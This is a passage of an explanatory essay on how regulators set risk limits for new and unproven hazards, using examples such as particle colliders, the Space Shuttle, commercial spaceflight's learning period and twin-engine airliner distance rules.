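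Weitzman had already put a ceiling on losses in his own model. He set a floor under consumption and tied it to λ, the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death. For an individual, λ is roughly 100 times annual consumption, which puts the floor at 1% of today's level. For the end of civilisation it should presumably be much higher, and a λ of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1%. The infinity disappears, but the result now depends on λ. If a catastrophe has probability q and η is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid it is

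q × λ ÷ (1 + q × λ)

For a probability of 0.5%, the share is 5% if λ is 10, 33% if λ is 100, and 83% if λ is 1,000. Weitzman used the last case as his example. Observing ordinary years, however many, would not help anyone choose among these values of λ.

This answers the complaint about infinity, but the ceiling still weakens the claim about experience. Weitzman acknowledges that for any fixed floor, the calculation converges on the true answer as observations accumulate. With the floor at 0.1% of today's consumption, Y can't fall below about −7. After ten observations, the product starts growing before it reaches the floor, so the extreme tail may dominate. After a hundred, it would start growing only far below the floor, so the extreme tail adds little. Experience can therefore settle the matter if the worst loss is known and the record is long enough, so the argument is much stronger for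 some hazards than for others.

Weitzman draws similar distinctions. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past impacts to assign a small and fairly reliable probability to a large asteroid strike. For genetically modified crops, there is almost no record of disasters to judge from, but there is a general reason to expect their genes not to overrun wild plants, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and the fittest have survived. He sees no comparable record or principle for rapid warming. He also accepts that losses are limited when a risk is confined to a small part of society's assets. By that test, a new airliner falls largely outside his argument, because even a total loss can harm only the people on board and on the ground.

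Weitzman did not claim to know how much caution the theorem requires. Alternatives to fossil fuels, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, have uncertain worst cases of their own, and he recognised the worry that a precautionary rule taken literally could stop all progress. He proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who leaves the tail out of a cost-benefit analysis has to explain why it doesn't matter. In a later exchange with his critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular technical form.

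### When the calculation is more doubtful than the disaster

Physicists can sometimes calculate a probability for an unprecedented disaster. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied to such calculations the weighted average that Bishop and colleagues later applied to aircraft. In its example, a report gives a one in a billion probability of catastrophe. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is one in a thousand, the probability rises to just over one in a million.

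They argue that flaws are common enough to make this realistic. Only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers are retracted, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers, expert physicists who knew the stakes were high, had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model.

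The paper's main case is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that collisions might create a form of matter that converts everything it touches, a black hole, or a bubble of altered vacuum that would destroy the universe as we know it. Physicists answered with a kind of natural operating history. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and stars for billions of years, often at energies higher than any machine can reach, and both still exist.

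A version of this argument supported the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, with a calculated risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw that the experts who approved the collider had missed. Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had been destroyed. When they corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, the bound on the risk fell below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

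Ord and colleagues considered how low the risk from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would have to be to count as acceptable. A disaster there could in principle kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without an argument for it.

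The issue depends on how likely a disaster is if the safety argument is wrong, and nobody knows how to estimate that. A physicist could reasonably object that a mistake in a safety paper does not make a dangerous black hole likely, because several unlikely pieces of physics would still all have to be true. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the LHC analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that such a number is not robust. So 10⁻⁴⁰ can't be treated as the risk, but this does not show that the risk is anywhere near 0.15% of the chance of an error.

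Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that additional uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. They answer that an estimate already close to zero has little room to fall. Another objection is that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. They answer that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Even if their own argument has a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion report should be read as about one in 10 million.

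A related worry is Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins every argument by threatening a vast enough harm, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

A collider's first catastrophic failure could be its last, so a record of safe operation is a poor basis for loosening its limits. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments, because two are less likely to both be wrong than one is alone. The LHC analysis followed this pattern, arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would be unlikely to lose their electric charge as a dangerous one must, and that any stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed the dense stars that astronomers observe. Ord and colleagues also want other people to repeat the calculations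 and a "red team" to try to show that the danger is real.

### The odds on the Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and lost two vehicles with everyone on board. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that managers in the early years put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. Other estimates from the period ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 35. NASA gave such estimates little weight, and its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said "Statistics don't count for anything" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

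NASA also relaxed a safeguard after a very short record. According to the online magazine Big Think, crews had no means of escape after the first four flights, which were tests, because the agency had concluded that the tests would resolve all the unknowns. But four successful flights are compatible with a risk of up to about 50% per flight.

After 30 years of flights, NASA's safety engineers used their latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. The newspaper report gives a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a 2014 conference paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, reproduces a slightly lower figure for the first flight, 1 in 12. These are also model results. The newspaper's figures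 imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. There was only one, but at those risks there would be one loss or none about a quarter of the time.

The first shuttle lost was Challenger, on the 25th flight, in January 1986. If the risk had been about 1 in 10 all along, the chance of the 24 earlier successes was about 7%, so NASA had been lucky, but not extraordinarily so. By the method behind the rule of three, 24 successes give a 95% upper bound of about 12% per flight, which is consistent with the estimate that the engineers reached 25 years later. The figure of 1 in 100,000 came from confidence in the design, not from the flight record.

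Challenger was lost after a failure of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between segments of its solid-fuel boosters. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 earlier Shuttle flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers came to accept this damage as normal. Each time a Shuttle returned safely with a scorched seal, they had another reason to think that the design could tolerate it. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

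Columbia broke up on its return in February 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured the heat shield during launch. There had been warnings of heat-shield damage too. Heat had burned through part of a wing flap in 1985, and the second flight after Challenger came back with the worst tile damage in the programme. Debris strikes had also increased after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a regulator's directive, and the estimated risk of losing a crew had risen by about 80%.

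Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and then dropped in steps after major events, because the accidents showed engineers what to fix. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smoother curve to the Shuttle and three families of unmanned rockets, and found that the chance of loss typically halved after about 40 flights. The unmanned rockets failed often enough at first to reveal their faults quickly, but the Shuttle's two worst faults remained because its early flights were lucky.

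### Near misses as evidence

Critics of the pessimistic view can reply that nobody has to wait for a disaster. Near misses and other precursors, meaning events that could have led to a disaster but did not, are more common and should reveal the danger sooner. The chance of a disaster through a given route is

P(precursor) × P(disaster, given the precursor)

A short record is often enough to estimate the first probability, the chance of trouble. After 24 Shuttle flights, NASA knew that 14 (58%) had had seal trouble. The second probability, the chance that trouble leads to a loss, is harder to estimate. All 14 flights survived, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 19% on the chance of losing a flight with seal trouble. Multiplying that by 58% gives an 11% bound for any flight, almost the same as the 12% bound from the 24 successes alone. NASA could therefore learn from near misses where the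 danger lay, but they hardly narrowed the estimate of its size.

To do that, engineers need evidence about the second step that does not depend on luck in service. For a backup system, they can get it by testing the system's response to thousands of demands, as engineers did with the protection software at Sizewell B. For a booster joint, they could test seals on the ground under the worst conditions expected in flight. Precursors are most informative when they lie on the same causal path as the disaster and people can measure how often the remaining defences hold. Without such measurements, one person can read a near miss as a warning while another reads it as proof of a safety margin.

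Precursors can also expose a bad model before a disaster does. Ord and colleagues suggest that a risk estimate should include predictions for smaller, more common accidents, which observers can compare with what happens. Anyone who believed that the Shuttle would fail once in 100,000 flights needed to explain why one of its critical seals malfunctioned on every second flight. Extrapolating from small accidents to large ones, as analysts have tried with nuclear accidents, requires the further assumption that the same process produces both.

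Benjamin and colleagues use the early record of new systems to derive a rule for setting limits. To estimate what a detailed analysis of the Shuttle's risk would have found at the time, they removed from a later model everything learned from the two accidents. The true risk was about five times the calculated risk before the 25th flight, and three times before the 87th. They therefore recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system and requiring the total to stay within the tolerance. For a system built from proven technology with little time pressure, the margin is about equal to the calculated risk. For new technology built on a tight schedule by an organisation that does not put safety first, it is about four times the calculated risk, and under extreme pressure up to nine times.

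The margin drops to zero only after at least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with positive signs that the risk has levelled off. This provisional limit suits hazards that cause failures fairly often. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk models tend to describe a mature vehicle, after early flights and tests have removed many of its faults. Early failures can correct their estimates when the real risk is around one in ten. But 125 flights without a failure show that the risk is probably below 2.4%, so they could not reveal an extreme accident that occurs once in a million flights.

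Some hazards have no smaller version to learn from. If a collider could cause a planetary disaster, it would not cause a series of minor ones first. In other cases, nobody has thought of the accident, so nobody recognises its precursors. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes this as a central difficulty in assessing advanced AI, and warns against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have never happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. For instance, they estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

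Carpenter and colleagues expect this process to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, but accept that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty. It could help a regulator identify which precursors to look for. It offers much weaker grounds for relaxing a limit, because the underwriters would have no record of past losses to check their figures against.

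## The case for one tolerance whatever the hazard's age

Bishop and colleagues' cap on a hazard's use rises as its operating record grows, while the tolerance stays fixed. Regulators often go further and hold new hazards to a stricter standard than old ones with the same estimated risk. Critics say that novelty should change the risk estimate, not the tolerance. They argue that the stricter standard counts the same uncertainty twice, slows the collection of evidence that would reduce it, and keeps older, more dangerous products in use.

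### Counting uncertainty twice

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), criticised the way American agencies estimated cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated a "plausible upper bound" for a chemical's risk, a figure that the true risk almost certainly did not exceed, rather than the most likely risk. Its analysts chose the more alarming assumption at each step, for instance that someone lives at the most polluted spot from birth to death and never goes indoors. The overestimates multiply, so doubling each of five factors makes the final estimate 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts tried two values for each of three factors and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

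Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report the expected risk and policy makers to decide how much risk to accept. Caution belongs in the second step, where the public can see it. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, a regulator can give cancer deaths more weight without overstating how likely they are.

An example shows what goes wrong when caution enters the estimate. Suppose that an old product is known to kill 10 of every million users, and that the regulator tolerates a risk of that size. A new product does the same job. Scientists think there is a 90% chance that it kills 1 user in a million and a 10% chance that it kills 30. Its expected risk per million users is

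0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

This figure already accounts for the doubt about the new product, since the 10% chance of the high rate contributes 3.0 of the 3.9. But a regulator who works from a 95% upper bound will use 30, because there is more than a 5% chance that the rate is that high. The regulator therefore rejects the new product, and people go on using one that is expected to kill 6.1 more of every million users. The 10% estimate can be rough, because the new product's expected risk stays below the existing product's 10 in a million unless the chance of the high rate exceeds 31%.

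Nichols and Zeckhauser use an example of two chemicals to argue that preferring a known risk to an uncertain one, as many people do, can be a mistake. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. A person exposed to B therefore has a 1 in 20,000 chance of cancer, half the chance from A.

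Risk aversion does not change this. A homeowner may sensibly pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a fire that has 1 chance in 1,000, although the expected loss is only $100, because insurance changes how bad the outcome is. With the chemicals, the possible outcomes are the same, cancer or no cancer, so only the probability matters to the person, whether it comes from settled science or from averaging over what scientists don't know.

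The argument is less simple for a whole population, because its members share the uncertainty. If 100,000 people were exposed, A would cause about 10 cancers a year, while B would probably cause none but might cause 100. Some people would choose A to avoid the chance of 100. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. They point out that one proposed rule, which weights an accident by the square of the number killed, would count one accident that kills 1,000 the same as a million separate deaths. They add that even someone who accepts such a weight should apply it to the deaths and not change the probabilities.

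They also noted a bias against novelty, a point they took from Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). Companies have to prove that new products are safe, whereas old ones stay on sale until somebody proves them harmful. Analysts seldom assess the risks of the old products that a new one would displace. Huber warned that regulation could freeze people "into a hazardous present when a safer future beckons".

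The weak part of the proposal is the source of its probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser admit that at several steps, such as extrapolating from animals to humans, nobody can judge objectively how likely each assumption is, so they resort to asking a number of experts. The Bayesian calculations showed that when there are no failures, the average depends heavily on the prior, and a company that wants its product approved has a reason to supply an optimistic one. Upper bounds are crude, but they are harder to argue down. The director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration also wrote, in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, that Congress may be wrong to think risk experts are overcautious.

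A single tolerance can still be strict on new systems. In the airliner example, a 1% chance that the safety case was wrong raised the expected failure rate to 10,000 times the claimed rate. A regulator who compares that expected rate with an ordinary tolerance will restrict the aircraft severely, without counting the same doubt again by tightening the tolerance.

### Learning by trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case against demanding proof of safety in advance. He compared anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering from them. He thought resilience usually worked better, because people who accept small dangers discover how to avoid larger ones, and rules that require "trial without error" prevent that discovery. According to a profile of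 him on the website Contemporary Thinkers, he argued that most improvements in medicine, public health and product design had come from trial and error, and that rules imposing the safest current practice exclude anything safer.

The two products above can show how much a limit on use delays learning. The odds that the new product has the high rate start at 1 to 9. A product with the high rate is less likely to get through n uses without a death, so after n such uses Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by e^(−29n/1,000,000), where 29 is the difference between the two rates in deaths per million uses. A regulator who uses a 95% upper bound will accept the product once the odds fall to 1 to 19, which takes about 26,000 uses without a death.

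Suppose people use one product or the other 100,000 times a year, and the regulator caps use of the new one until it passes this test. The last column of the table gives the expected deaths from continuing to use the old product, compared with switching everyone at once.

| New product's uses allowed per year | Time to 26,000 uses | Extra expected deaths while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (no cap) | 3 months | 0 |
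| 10,000 | 2.6 years | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 26 years | 16 |

Evidence comes only from use, so cutting permitted use by a factor of 100 makes the wait for enough evidence 100 times longer. The strictest cap is meant to protect people until the regulator knows more, but the regulator will learn almost nothing for a generation while that cap is in place.

With a fixed tolerance, the regulator can also tighten the limit quickly, based on evidence about the product rather than its age. If the first person to use the new product died of it, the chance that the product has the high rate would rise from 10% to 77%. Its expected risk would rise to about 23 in a million, well above the tolerance of 10, so the limit would tighten.

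Wildavsky's argument sometimes favours the older product. He warned that banning chemicals with very low known toxicity and long records of use could push people towards substitutes that were much less well understood. Someone who applies one tolerance to old and new products has to accept this too, because a long record can show that a risk is small. A substitute with no recorded deaths may have a higher expected risk than an old product with a few.

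Trial and error also depends on people noticing the errors. If a product causes cancer 20 years after use, 26,000 people could use it for three months without apparent harm, and that would not be evidence that it is safe. The calculation assumes that each death happens soon after use and that someone connects it with the product.

### Accident rates by jet generation

The claim that new designs are usually safer is easiest to check for airliners. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations. The table gives the last ten-year average rate that Airbus reports for each generation. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or damaged too badly to be worth repairing.

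| Generation | First in service | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: early jets, dials and gauges | 1952 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2: better autopilots | 1964 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3: electronic displays and flight computers | 1980 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4: fly-by-wire (computers carry out the pilot's commands) | 1988 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Some of the improvement comes from specific design changes. Fatal accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground were 87% less frequent in the third generation than in the second, mainly because of better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Fatal losses of control fell by 91% between the third and fourth generations, after manufacturers introduced software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle.

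The table overstates the effect of design, though. The first generation's average ends in about 1981 and the second's in about 2008, and by 2025 flying had become safer for other reasons, including training and regulation, as Airbus acknowledges. It is fairer to compare the third and fourth generations, which airlines now fly side by side, and the fourth generation's fatal accident rate is about a third as high. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. Its figures also leave out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including that crash would raise the fourth generation's rate only slightly, because the generation has made roughly 160 million flights in ten years.

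The first years of service matter most for provisional limits, but Airbus does not show them. Its averages for each generation begin in the tenth year and cover only years with more than a million flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2005) plotted accident rates against years since introduction, on a scale that ran to 60 serious accidents per million departures. The average for the world's jets in 1995–2004 was about 1.1, so some generation of jets seems to have been dozens of times more dangerous at the start than a mature fleet. Airbus cautions in its 1958–2017 edition that there were few flights in the 1960s, so a handful of crashes could produce the high rates of that period.

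In Boeing's data, newer versions of an aircraft often have lower accident rates than their predecessors, but not always. The original 737s had 1.31 hull losses per million departures up to the end of 2004, and the version that followed in the 1980s had 0.36. The next version, introduced in the late 1990s, had none. Six other recent types also had no hull losses, but four of the seven had made fewer than a million departures. Even a million departures without a hull loss would only put the 95% upper bound on the rate at 3 per million, which is higher than the recorded rate of most older types. The MD-11, which was developed from the DC-10, had a higher rate than its predecessor, at 3.45 hull losses per million departures against 2.71.

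A regulator can use this history when estimating a new design's risk. If successive designs of the same kind have usually been safer, a new one should start with a lower estimated risk than a system with no predecessors. But the history does not show that regulators could have relaxed the standards for new jets. Each generation entered service only after its manufacturer had satisfied certification rules, and those rules may be part of why it was safer.

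### The learning period for commercial spaceflight

American law on private spaceflight gives a new industry more freedom than an old one. Under a 2004 law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches and protects people on the ground, but it may not propose most rules for the safety of the people on board. Congress calls this restriction a learning period and intended it to let companies develop their vehicles without burdensome oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), companies must still train and medically screen their crews, tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle. Companies and passengers also sign waivers of claims against each other.

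The FAA may regulate a design feature or practice after it has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. This is close to Wildavsky's recommended policy of making rules after errors occur.

The restriction was due to end in 2012, but Congress kept extending it. When the FAA formed a committee in April 2023 to prepare for regulation, the end date was October 2023. Congress then moved it to January 2024, March 2024, January 2025 and, in December 2024, to 1 January 2028. Bills in the previous two years would have extended it to 2031 or for five years from enactment. In *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, the Alliance for Space Development asked for at least eight more years.

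Private companies were slow to gain experience of carrying people to space. Apart from test flights, none did so under FAA licence between the first private flight in 2004 and 2018. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted 12 operations with people on board in 2023. By May 2025 there had been 51 such missions since 2004, of which 36 were suborbital, meaning that they went up and came down without circling the Earth. On one of the 36, a test flight in 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up, killing one crew member and injuring the other. The 15 orbital missions had no such failure.

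These numbers are too small to show much about the risk per flight. One failure in 36 flights gives a 95% upper bound of about 12.5% per flight, and 15 clean flights give about 18%. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show a calculated risk of losing the crew below 1 in 270. Showing that from flight experience alone would take about 810 flights without a loss, or nearly 70 years at the 2023 rate. Private orbital flight also has not been a test of doing without safety standards, because NASA, its largest customer, sets its own. Boeing's Starliner, which NASA also intended to carry its astronauts, left two of them on the space station for more than nine months after technical failures. Its next flight with a crew will not take place until 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (2026).

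Congress had hoped that companies would use the time to agree on voluntary safety standards. In a 2023 assessment for the FAA, the RAND Corporation did not find that the restriction had helped produce standards, measures of readiness or preparedness for regulation. The FAA suggested that the absence of rules might have slowed work on standards, since companies had no performance requirements to aim at. RAND reported that companies may hesitate to share data on mishaps for fear of helping competitors. The FAA issued no rule after the 2014 crash, and the crash investigators did not recommend one.

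The operators on the FAA's advisory committee, however, unanimously described the learning period as crucial to a safe industry, and a SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze vehicle designs before better technology arrived. The committee thought it might take decades for flights to become routine enough to regulate. The FAA published indicators of readiness in 2017, but RAND criticised them for lacking precise definitions and targets. With no stated amount of evidence that would end the learning period, Congress has repeatedly moved its end date.

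If the only reason for this policy is that the industry is young, a supporter of one tolerance for all hazards should find it as hard to justify as extra strictness for new hazards. A better reason would be that the passengers know the risk and choose it, while people on the ground do not. That would justify a higher tolerance for the passengers for as long as it remained true, however old the industry became.

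### Caps, bans and losses that cannot be undone

The delay in the table above comes from a fixed cap, and most of it would disappear if the regulator raised the cap as the product's safety record grew. Suppose that a new product starts at the strictest level, about 83 uses a month, and the regulator triples the allowance every month as long as nobody dies, until it reaches full demand of about 8,300. The product then passes 26,000 uses in just under seven months, compared with three months without a cap and 26 years with a fixed one. Wildavsky's objection therefore applies fully to bans and fixed limits, but much less to limits that relax as use accumulates.

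Holding back can also save lives without any change in the tolerance, if a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose that a choice between the two products will commit the next 10 million users. Choosing the new product immediately leads to 39 expected deaths, and staying with the old one leads to 100. If a short trial could reveal the new product's true rate first, the regulator would adopt it in the good case, with 10 deaths, and keep the old one in the bad case, with 100. The average over both cases is

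0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19

The trial saves 20 lives on average before subtracting losses from the delay. A provisional limit is worthwhile here because new information could change the decision, even though the new product's expected risk of 3.9 in a million was within the tolerance from the start. If the regulator could withdraw the product as soon as deaths appeared, general use would provide the same information, and the case for a separate trial would be weaker. With a slow-acting poison, withdrawal would come too late to help people already exposed.

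Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from when the slightest error might spread into catastrophe. This exception depends on how large and lasting the loss would be, so an old hazard that could destroy a city deserves the same strictness as a new one with the same chance of doing so.

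Age still matters indirectly, because the worst case of a new hazard is usually less well known. Nichols and Zeckhauser's method uses the average loss, and Weitzman argued that for some hazards this average depends almost entirely on the size of losses that nobody has observed. This is hardly a problem for pesticides that cause scattered cancers, since the number of victims has an obvious ceiling and one year's mistake can be corrected the next. For a collider that might destroy the planet, however, there is no agreed figure to compare with the tolerance.

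Refusing a new hazard also has drawbacks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a strong precautionary rule forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. How much this matters depends on what people would do instead. Keeping a safer airliner out of service leaves passengers on the older one, while delaying a tourist rocket leaves its passengers at home, where their risk of dying that day is far lower.

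## Twin-engine airliners and the distance from an airport

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so losing an engine over an ocean is dangerous mainly because the other might stop before the aircraft reaches an airport. Regulators therefore limit how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner may fly, measured in flying time on one engine in still air. American regulators set the limit at 60 minutes in 1953, and by 2018 they allowed some airliners to fly 330 minutes from an airport. They based much of that increase on engine data. In April 2018, new evidence about one engine model led them to cut the limit sharply for the aircraft that used it.

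### How the limit grew from 60 minutes

In 1936, an airline that wanted to fly aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were usable airfields at least every 100 miles along the route, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). The 60-minute limit of 1953 covered aircraft with two or three engines, and regulators exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964. The FAA later raised the limit for twins in steps.

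| Year | Longest time from an airport | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean only, after a safety review of the area, aircraft and airline |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Engines with a service record, and a fix for each problem found in it |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | No more than 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and a year of flying at 120 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific only, for airlines with 180-minute approval, when nearer airports were unavailable |
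| 2007 | 240 minutes and beyond | Certain remote regions, and no more than 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for newly approved aircraft |

Pilots and regulators call these flights ETOPS, which originally referred to extended-range flights by twins. The first twin approved under the 1985 guidelines was the Boeing 767-200ER, according to *Extended Range Operation of Twin-Engine Commercial Airplanes*. The FAA then had no numerical standard for engine reliability. Its staff looked for the cause of every engine problem in service and made the repair a condition of approval, as the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) explains. They added repairs as new problems appeared, and airlines complained that they had no say in the changes. After the 1988 guidance introduced shutdown rates, the FAA could judge whether a fleet was safe enough without ordering a fix for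 every fault.

Since 2007, a newly approved twin's limit beyond 180 minutes has depended on whichever safety system runs out first, such as cargo-hold fire suppression, rather than on engine reliability. To fly twins more than 240 minutes from an airport, an airline also needs about two years of experience, including at least one at 240 minutes, according to Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018). The FAA still lists its 2008 guidance as active.

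### What the engines have to show

The in-flight shutdown rate is the number of times engines of a given type stop in the air per 1,000 hours they run. A twin adds two engine-hours for each hour it flies. The FAA (2007) uses a rolling 12-month average. It counts a shutdown even if the pilot restarts the engine at once, but it does not count an engine that relights automatically or one that keeps running without giving the thrust the pilot wants.

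The thresholds apply to each combination of aircraft and engine:

- Up to 120 minutes, the rate may be no higher than 0.05, or one shutdown in 20,000 engine-hours. If it is above 0.02, the manufacturer must also list changes that would bring it down to 0.02.
- Up to 180 minutes, the rate may be no higher than 0.02, or one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours.
- Beyond 180 minutes, the rate may be no higher than 0.01, or one shutdown in 100,000 engine-hours.

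The combination must also have run for at least 250,000 engine-hours in service, though the FAA may accept fewer if the manufacturer has other evidence, such as experience with the engine on another aircraft. A fleet with a shutdown rate at the 180-minute threshold would have about five shutdowns in that time. With the Jeffreys prior, that record gives a 90% band of about 0.009 to 0.039 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The top of the band is about four times the bottom, compared with nearly 1,000 times after a record with no failures.

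The same minimum is less convincing for the strictest threshold. A fleet with two shutdowns in 250,000 hours passes with a recorded rate of 0.008 per 1,000 hours, but the uncertainty band runs from about 0.002 to 0.022. Engines that only just met the 180-minute standard could easily have produced the same record.

The FAA counts hours and shutdowns on all flights by the airframe-engine combination worldwide, including short flights over land. A limit on distance from an airport therefore hardly slows learning, unlike the cap on the new product in the previous section. A new twin can build up engine-hours on flights between cities an hour apart, where a pilot who loses an engine can land quickly. A hundred such aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would reach 250,000 engine-hours in about four months.

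Under the 1988 guidance, each airline also had to gain its own experience. It had to fly a particular combination of airframe and engine for 12 months before it could apply for 120 minutes, then fly at 120 minutes for another 12 months before it could apply for 180. The FAA could shorten these periods, or accept simulated operations in place of some of them. The year at 120 minutes tested the airline's maintenance and planning, which the worldwide engine record did not measure.

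The shutdown rate of a single airline is often too noisy to be useful. The FAA gives the example of ten twins that each fly ten hours a day, or 73,000 engine-hours a year in total. One shutdown raises their rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the strictest limit, and keeps it there for a year. Even if their engines met the 0.01 standard exactly, there would be a 52% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. The FAA therefore does not withdraw an airline's approval for a high rate alone, but first considers whether the shutdowns have a common cause and whether the airline's repairs are working.

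### The chance of losing both engines

Let λ be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight in hours, and t the time needed to reach an airport. The chance that one of the two engines stops during the flight is about 2λT. The chance that the other engine then stops during the diversion is about λt. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both engines on one flight is

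2λT × λt = 2λ²Tt

The table applies this to a ten-hour flight and assumes, pessimistically, that the aircraft is always at its maximum distance from an airport.

| Time to an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine stops during the diversion | Chance of losing both engines on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
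| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 42 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 91 million |

Because λ is squared, a modest improvement in engine reliability makes up for a much longer diversion. By this calculation, a twin three hours from an airport with λ at 0.02 is safer than one an hour away with λ at 0.05. The FAA could therefore relax the limit without accepting more risk. Bishop and colleagues recommend the same for a cap that rises with the operating record.

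At 180 minutes from an airport, the risk of losing both engines is about 2.4 in a billion per flight hour, not far from the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures. The FAA measures the rate of single-engine shutdowns, which are common enough to count, and uses it to calculate the chance of losing both engines. This takes far less operating experience than testing the standard directly.

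The FAA's calculations are relative. Its staff did not choose an acceptable number of crashes and work backwards to a limit. They started from the existing twin flights, whose record they considered excellent, and asked what changes would leave the risk the same. The FAA set out a version of this model in 2003, in which L is the length of the route, D the average distance to an airport, and E the shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours:

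risk index = L × D × E²

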